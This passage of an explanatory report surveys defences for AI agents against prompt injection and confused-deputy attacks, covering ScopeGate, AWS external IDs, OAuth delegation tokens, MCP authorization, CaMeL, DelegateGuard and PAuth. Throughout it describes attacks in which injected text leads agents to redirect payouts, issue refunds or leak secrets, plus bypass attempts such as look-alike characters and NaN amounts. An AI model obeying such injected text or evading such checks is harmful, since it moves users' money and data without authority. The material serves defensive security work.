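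The comparison between the two groups has no confidence interval. Mellafe Zuvic chose the cheaper group because its prices suit agents that handle a lot of traffic, but has no data on which models companies use for this work. The results are better evidence that the choice of model matters than that cheap agents in general fail 60% of the time. Even the flagship models' average failure rate would be too high for an agent that could move money without further checks.

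### Checking each call with ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed repair, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call in order:

1. **Scope.** The operator's rules must include the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted value, such as an account or web address, must be on the operator's list for it.
3. **Money.** A payment must be a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
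4. **Idempotency.** Some actions need a key, supplied from outside the model, that identifies the request so that repeating it does not repeat the action.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

In a demonstration with a simulated shop, a fixed model output contained a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the operator's list contained only the shop's own account.

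No model takes part in the decision, and the rules must also come from outside the model. If the model could add an account to the approved list, text that caused it to request the payment could also cause it to approve the recipient. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no rule come from a model's output at any stage, even if the operator writes the rules before the agent runs. The rules must also stay fixed throughout a conversation.

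ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, including look-alike characters, altered tool names and unusual amounts. An earlier version had accepted NaN, the special value for "not a number", because its comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed this error using these tests, so the result partly reflects repairs made in response to them.

In another test, an attacking model received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed requests, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. This adaptive test is harder than the fixed one, but it used only one attacking model and few rounds.

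ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test, but ten calls are too few to show that it rarely blocks useful work. A check that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

Safin and colleagues provide separate evidence that a check outside the model can work even when an agent is completely compromised. In their second attack, they replaced the reviewing agent with a routine that forged approvals and held the secret key for signing them. Without further checks, the system carried out every unsafe task. Requiring a signature did not help, because the attacker could produce a valid one. A separate policy check stopped every unsafe task and blocked no safe ones.

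At first, this policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks. They then wrote a policy that considered only the proposed action and what it would affect, and got the same result. But they had also written the tasks, and the new policy matched the labels in all 60 cases. The experiment shows that software can enforce a correct policy against a compromised agent, but an operator may find writing a correct policy much harder.

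### What a check on one call can miss

ScopeGate's published decision procedure does not use the identity of the user or agent behind a request. In the shop, it could refuse a refund to an unknown account, but it would accept one to an approved customer even if the mailbox subagent had no right to request refunds. It would also allow the salary query if the operator had approved that query for administrators and used the same rules for everyone. An operator could write separate rules for each user and agent, but the check would then need reliable information about which user or agent started each request.

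It also checks each payment separately. If the ceiling is $500, an agent could make 20 payments of $500 to an approved account, $10,000 in total, as long as each had its own key. Enforcing a limit on the total would require a record of earlier payments.

Surapani and colleagues explain that a check near the model can use more information about the task, but a subagent may bypass it by calling a tool another way. A check at the outside service is harder to bypass, but the service may have only the credential and the contents of the call. An email service, for example, may have to allow all of an agent's messages to outside addresses or block them all. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in both places. Mellafe Zuvic says that ScopeGate could run inside the application or at a gateway to outside services, but tested it only inside the application.

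### Tasks without a list of permitted values

ScopeGate could protect the shop's payouts because the operator knew the correct account in advance. For many tasks, the operator can't list the correct values beforehand. The price of a flight is unknown until the agent searches for it, and a company may need to pay a supplier it has never used. Per-call authorization may still work in such cases, depending on which values are unknown.

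A rule can sometimes set a range instead of listing exact values. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The task specifies the destination, the date and a limit of $1,500, and a subagent finds a flight for $847. Software needs no list of fares to refuse a $2,000 ticket or a flight to another city. It would still accept a $1,400 ticket when a cheaper one was available, so the range limits the loss but does not ensure that the agent does the task well.

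The user in this example never mentioned $1,500, so somebody has to supply that number. A model could derive a limit from the user's request, but this breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives limits from tasks in ordinary language, and warn that the wording may be ambiguous or that a manipulated prompt may lead to a limit that is too high. One compromise is to fix the limit before the agent reads any outside material, so that an instruction on a travel website could not change it. The model could still misunderstand the user, but an operator could reduce that risk by setting a maximum that the model cannot raise.

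Other values legitimately come from outside material. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that orders the ingredients listed in a website's recipe. The website can reasonably determine the ingredients, but an instruction in the recipe to use a particular payment card should have no effect. A rule can allow any ingredients and restrict the card to one the user has chosen. This works because the website needs to control only the ingredients, which are harmless.

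A new supplier's account number has to come from outside, and the invoice that provides it could be forged. A list of approved accounts would block both genuine and fraudulent payments to new accounts, as would a rule against using account numbers from incoming documents. Somebody has to confirm the number independently, for example by calling the supplier, and then add it to the list. This is reasonable for an occasional large payment, but if an agent needed approval for hundreds of small actions a day, people might stop reading the requests carefully, as Claude Code's users did.

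The objection is strongest for free text. An operator can list the people an agent may email, but not every acceptable message. Surapani and colleagues note that an email can pass every format check and still contain customer data from a different task. Software could track where the data came from, as Rajani and colleagues proposed for ordinary programs. But a model may summarize or reword the data before sending it, and Surapani and colleagues list tracking data through summaries as an unsolved problem.

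## Credentials that limit what a delegate can ask for

A service on another company's computers receives only a request and a credential from an agent, so the agent's local restrictions do not apply there. Any limit on the request has to be in the credential, in the service's rules, or in software that checks the request before it arrives.

### One vendor with access to many accounts

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) often hire outside vendors to monitor their accounts. A customer can give a vendor access without sharing a password by creating a role, an identity with its own permissions that others can take on temporarily. The role's permission policy lists what it may do, and its trust policy lists who may take it on. Each role has a name that is not secret.

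AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a hypothetical vendor, Example Corp, that tracks spending for many customers. Suppose a bakery and a florist are both customers, and each has a role that trusts Example Corp. If the florist enters the name of the bakery's role as its own, Example Corp takes on that role and shows the florist the bakery's data. AWS allows this because the bakery's trust policy permits requests from Example Corp.

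This fits Hardy's definition closely. Example Corp has authority from both customers, the florist designates the role, and the request to AWS doesn't show which customer Example Corp is acting for.

The external ID identifies which customer made a request. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique number, such as 12345 for the bakery and 67890 for the florist. The bakery adds a condition to its trust policy so that only requests with 12345 can take on the role. If the florist enters the bakery's role name again, Example Corp sends it with the florist's number, and AWS refuses the request.

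The florist gains nothing by learning the bakery's external ID, because the florist can't make Example Corp send it. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains that the ID therefore doesn't have to be secret, as long as no two customers share one and the vendor reliably authenticates its customers.

The protection fails if customers can choose or edit their own IDs, because the florist could then enter the bakery's role name and ID. It also fails if the bakery forgets to add the condition. Dileepan and McDowell, in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*, recommend that vendors try to take on each new role without an external ID and reject the setup if the attempt succeeds.

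Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* reports that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% had a correct web page, but their servers did not properly validate the ID. The survey is several years old, so the rates may have changed.

Even a correct external ID does not protect the bakery from Example Corp itself. AWS warns that a third party can access anything the role's permission policy allows. A dishonest vendor, or an attacker who has taken over an honest one, can send the right ID for every customer. The ID also identifies a customer, not a task. If Example Corp used an AI agent that followed a malicious instruction while working for the bakery, the agent's requests would still carry the bakery's ID, 12345.

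AWS's own services can also be confused deputies. CloudTrail, its logging service, can write to a storage bucket in another customer's account. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, any AWS customer who knows the bucket's name can have logs written there. AWS's services therefore include the account they are acting for in such requests, and the bucket's owner can add a rule that accepts only requests made for particular accounts. This doesn't require a vendor to manage an ID, but it works only if the owner adds the rule.

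### Tokens that identify the user and the delegate

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a user's account at another service. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues the program an access token. The token's scope lists the kinds of access it allows, such as reading orders. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

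A service that receives a token may need to call another service to finish the job. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to exchange the token for a new one suited to the next call. The new token can work in one of two ways:

- **Impersonation:** the token identifies only the user. The next service cannot distinguish the program using the token from the user.
- **Delegation:** the token identifies the user as its subject and the program acting for the user as its actor. The next service can apply rules to both.

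To get a delegation token, a program sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the actor. The user's token can list who may act for the user, so the server can refuse any other actor.

### From a manager to an agent to a subagent

Suppose the manager of the shop in the earlier example asks the shop's support agent which orders are late, and the agent delegates the lookup to a subagent. The manager is signed in to the shop's application, which holds a token for reading orders and customer records and for issuing refunds.

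1. The application exchanges the manager's token for one that identifies the support agent as the actor. It leaves out refunds, which the task doesn't need.
2. The support agent exchanges its token for one that identifies the subagent as the actor. It asks only for permission to read orders.
3. The subagent sends this token to the orders API with its request.

| Token holder | Subject | Current actor | Scope |
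|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's application | Manager | None | `orders.read customers.read refunds.write` |
| Support agent | Manager | Support agent | `orders.read customers.read` |
| Subagent | Manager | Subagent | `orders.read` |

The main contents of the subagent's token could look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "orders-api",
  "sub": "manager",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "expires_in_seconds": 60,
  "act": {
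    "sub": "order-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

A real token gives its expiry as a date and time, and an authorization server usually signs it. The orders API can check that the signature is valid, that the token is meant for the orders API (`aud`), that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. The API can also check that the manager may see the orders and that this subagent is allowed to make requests. If a customer's email leads the subagent to request a refund, the payment API can refuse because the token is meant for the orders API and its scope does not include refunds.

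The standard by Jones and colleagues allows an API to keep earlier actors, such as the support agent, as a history, but forbids it to use them when deciding on access. If the orders API follows the standard, it therefore cannot make the subagent's access depend on whether the support agent sent it.

The standard also does not require scope to shrink. It leaves the authorization server's policy to determine whether a new token is narrower. The chain above is safe only if the server refuses to add any scope that the previous token lacked. Otherwise, a hijacked support agent could obtain `refunds.write` by asking for it.

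A request that covers several services can also be broader than it looks. A program that needs to read customer records at one service and change orders at another might ask for a single token with `read` and `write` that works at both. Jones and colleagues explain that this requests both kinds of access at both services, so the program could also change customer records. The program can avoid this by requesting two tokens, one with `read` for customer records and one with `write` for orders.

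If the manager cancels the task, revoking the original token does not automatically revoke the tokens derived from it. An authorization server can be set up to revoke those too, but otherwise the subagent's token works until it expires, which is a good reason to make it expire quickly.

Different systems may also record the delegation chain differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent actors across token types.

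### MCP's rules for tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, also builds on OAuth. It makes authorization optional, but a developer who supports it over HTTP has to tie each token to one MCP server, and that server has to reject tokens issued for any other server.

An MCP server often acts as a proxy for another company's API. The other company's authorization server may know the proxy by one fixed ID, no matter which AI application is using it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that such a proxy can become a confused deputy if three other conditions also hold:

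- New applications can register themselves with the proxy.
- The other company's authorization server uses a cookie to remember that the user has approved the proxy.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each application separately.

A malicious application can then register with the proxy, and its author can trick the user into opening a link that requests access. The authorization server recognizes the cookie and skips its approval page, so the malicious application gets access that the user meant to give to a different application. The cookie is an ambient authority here, as in cross-site request forgery.

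Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that a proxy with a fixed ID "MUST obtain user consent for each dynamically registered client" before sending the user to the other company. The proxy's approval page must name the application, list the access it requests and show where the tokens will go. The same revision deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers. In the replacement, an application identifies itself with a web address, but a server may accept applications the user has never seen, so the proxy still needs to get the user's consent for each one.

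An MCP server could also try to avoid becoming a confused deputy by forwarding the client's token unchanged to the API behind it, so that it uses its caller's authority instead of its own. But if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others. The API may also rely on token checks that the MCP server never made, and the API's logs may record the wrong program as the source of the request.

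The current text therefore states that an MCP server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client", so the server needs a separate token for the API. The rule does not require this separate token to identify the user or to have a narrower scope. A server could follow the rule and still use one powerful token for every caller, leaving the API unable to tell callers apart.

Scope can also grow during a task. If a token does not cover a request, the MCP server can specify the scope required. The client should then request a token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This preserves access needed for other operations, but a long-running agent may collect far more authority than its next step needs.

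Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that more than 40% of 7,973 remote MCP servers in use offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Eight requirements and what meets them

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi aim for a system in which an attacker who fully controls a model's output still cannot exceed the authority delegated to the agent. They derive eight requirements from this and compare them with four agent systems and nine security standards. The table covers the four systems' defaults and OAuth token exchange.

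| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API can trace authority back to a person | No | Partly | Yes |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No | Partly |
| A stolen token does not work for another program | No | Partly | No |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Disputed | No |
| Revocation promptly reaches every point that checks tokens | No | Disputed | No |
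| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | Disputed | Partly |
| Software outside the model decides what to allow | No | Partly | No |

"Disputed" marks where Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings of MCP differ between two parts of their paper. In one part, they rate changing keys and revocation as partly covered and the log as absent. In the other, they reverse these ratings.

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens come closest. Any holder can add restrictions to these tokens but can't remove them. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to issue an agent a token that carries fewer permissions than its parent's, is tied to that agent, is short-lived and is checked outside the model.

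The researchers built a broker that combines these features in about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call without consulting a model. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the broker reduced the actions available to an attacker who controlled a subagent from all 8,100 to an average of 1.5. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second. The tests show that the code enforces its rules with little delay, but they used no live model, and the number of available actions was small because the researchers defined each subagent's task narrowly.

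Tying a token to one program's secret key protects against theft. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports eight planned tests of one method, including the use of a stolen token without its key, and all eight gave the right result. Tying the token to a key does not help with a confused deputy, because the program presenting the token is its rightful holder.

### The right scope and the wrong purpose

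If every agent system met all eight requirements, an agent could still misuse a correctly narrowed token. The shop's subagent needs `orders.read` to find late orders, but that scope may let it read every order the shop has received. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $100. The bank can ask the user to allow transfers, but the usual OAuth scope cannot specify the amount or the recipient. A hijacked agent could therefore use a valid token to send a different amount to somebody else.

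More detailed scopes help only partly. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets an access request include values such as a payment amount. But Sharma and colleagues point out that each call would then need its own approval, and users would face too many to check carefully. Some values are also unknown in advance. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at one bank using an account at another, nobody can write the amount into a token before the agent looks up the balance.

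A person or a program also has to translate the task into limits. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* listed by hand the actions and resources that each test task needed. ScopeGate similarly relies on an operator. Three other designs try to connect a request more closely to its purpose by tracking where data came from, restricting where it may go, or deriving the permitted call from the task itself.

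### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. A separate, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted material such as emails, but cannot send instructions to the planning model.

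This prevents an email from adding a step to the plan, but an attacker could still change the data that a legitimate step uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the address in the team's meeting notes, and an attacker has replaced that address with their own. The agent would still follow the plan, but it would send the report to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore attaches two records to every value, one listing its sources and the other listing who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their records to a policy, which allows or denies the call. In the example, the policy could check the address against the report's list of readers and deny the call if the address is not on the list. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are closer to the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues than to Hardy's unforgeable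 references.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email cannot stop an injected instruction from sending sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can decide whether to allow the email based on the data in it. This makes the agent more complicated, since developers have to write the policies and keep accurate records for the data. The paper also criticizes the use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyze a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow.

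The separation also makes some legitimate tasks awkward. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague requested in an email, the planning model cannot write the full plan without the email's contents.

### DelegateGuard and the destination of data

CaMeL's records describe data, but they do not by themselves show which subagent may use an authority or whether somebody has revoked it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches this information to a grant. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, labels for the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A software adapter creates the first grant from the user's task, and in the prototype it uses templates to do so.

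An agent can pass on a grant only if the new one satisfies all of these conditions:

- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, and depth is the number of delegations remaining. The child's purpose must also be the same as the parent's or part of it.

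For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent has a subagent format the summary. The agent may send data to the user and to internal systems, but the subagent may send it only to the user. If text in the contract tells the subagent to send clauses to an outside address, a monitor outside the model blocks the transfer because the address is not in the subagent's grant. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the agent's grant and every grant derived from it, which OAuth token exchange does not do by default.

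Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows. In 45 simple attacks, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action 42 times and Llama-3.2-3B proposed it 44 times. Both are small, old models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The monitor blocked every proposal, which is unsurprising because each attack needed something outside the grant.

In a harder test, Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages with other agents and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents still completed all 45 harmless workflows with DelegateGuard in place. Each check took one to two microseconds, excluding the rest of the agent's work.

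All nine leaks were in code review, where the subagent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. The monitor checks the type of data and the destination but not the text, so it treats a useful comment and one containing a secret the same way. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this applies to any monitor that ignores the content and amount of data. If it permits an action that sends data somewhere the attacker can see, it also permits the same action with a secret in it.

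An agent can still state an acceptable purpose for a harmful comment, because the purpose is a text label that the monitor compares with the grant. Most of DelegateGuard's protection comes from its limits on data, destinations and who holds each grant.

A simple list of allowed destinations prevented leaks as well as DelegateGuard did in several of the tests. In ten further cases, DelegateGuard blocked actions that the list permitted: five that an agent attempted after the user had canceled the task, and five that would have sent the wrong type of data to an allowed destination. Checking outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in one comparison but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

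DelegateGuard also depends heavily on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 simple attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before.

### Deriving the permitted call from the task

Sharma and colleagues' PAuth comes closest to checking a request against what the user asked for. Each service receives the user's task and uses a language model once to translate it into a formula for the call the service should receive. Ordinary code then compares the agent's actual call with the formula.

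In the example with two banks, the paying bank's formula sets the payment to a quarter of the balance at the other bank. If the balance is $400, the paying bank accepts a payment of $100 to the other bank, but not $101, and not $100 to anybody else. The agent cannot invent a different balance, because the other bank signs the figure together with a record of how it was produced. If a call does not match the formula, the service asks the user.

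Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 harmless tasks and 634 harmful calls that changed a value, used a different tool or ignored a condition in the task. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the calls. This is stronger evidence than a test of narrow scopes would be, since many of the harmful calls used the right tool with the wrong details.

The tests assume that the user's request has one meaning and that the user has reviewed it carefully. If somebody asks an agent to "pay Bob what I owe him", the services may need information that the request does not contain. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. They also trust each service's model to translate the task correctly. Four models did so in every case from one established benchmark, but harder tasks may produce errors. Sharma and colleagues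 expect most errors to cause unnecessary requests for approval rather than unauthorized actions.

PAuth also requires much more from outside services than a narrower token does. Every service must read the user's task and have access to a language model, and it must sign the values it returns if other services rely on them. A shop can narrow its own subagent's token today if its authorization server supports token exchange, but it cannot add PAuth's checks to a payment company's API without that company's cooperation.
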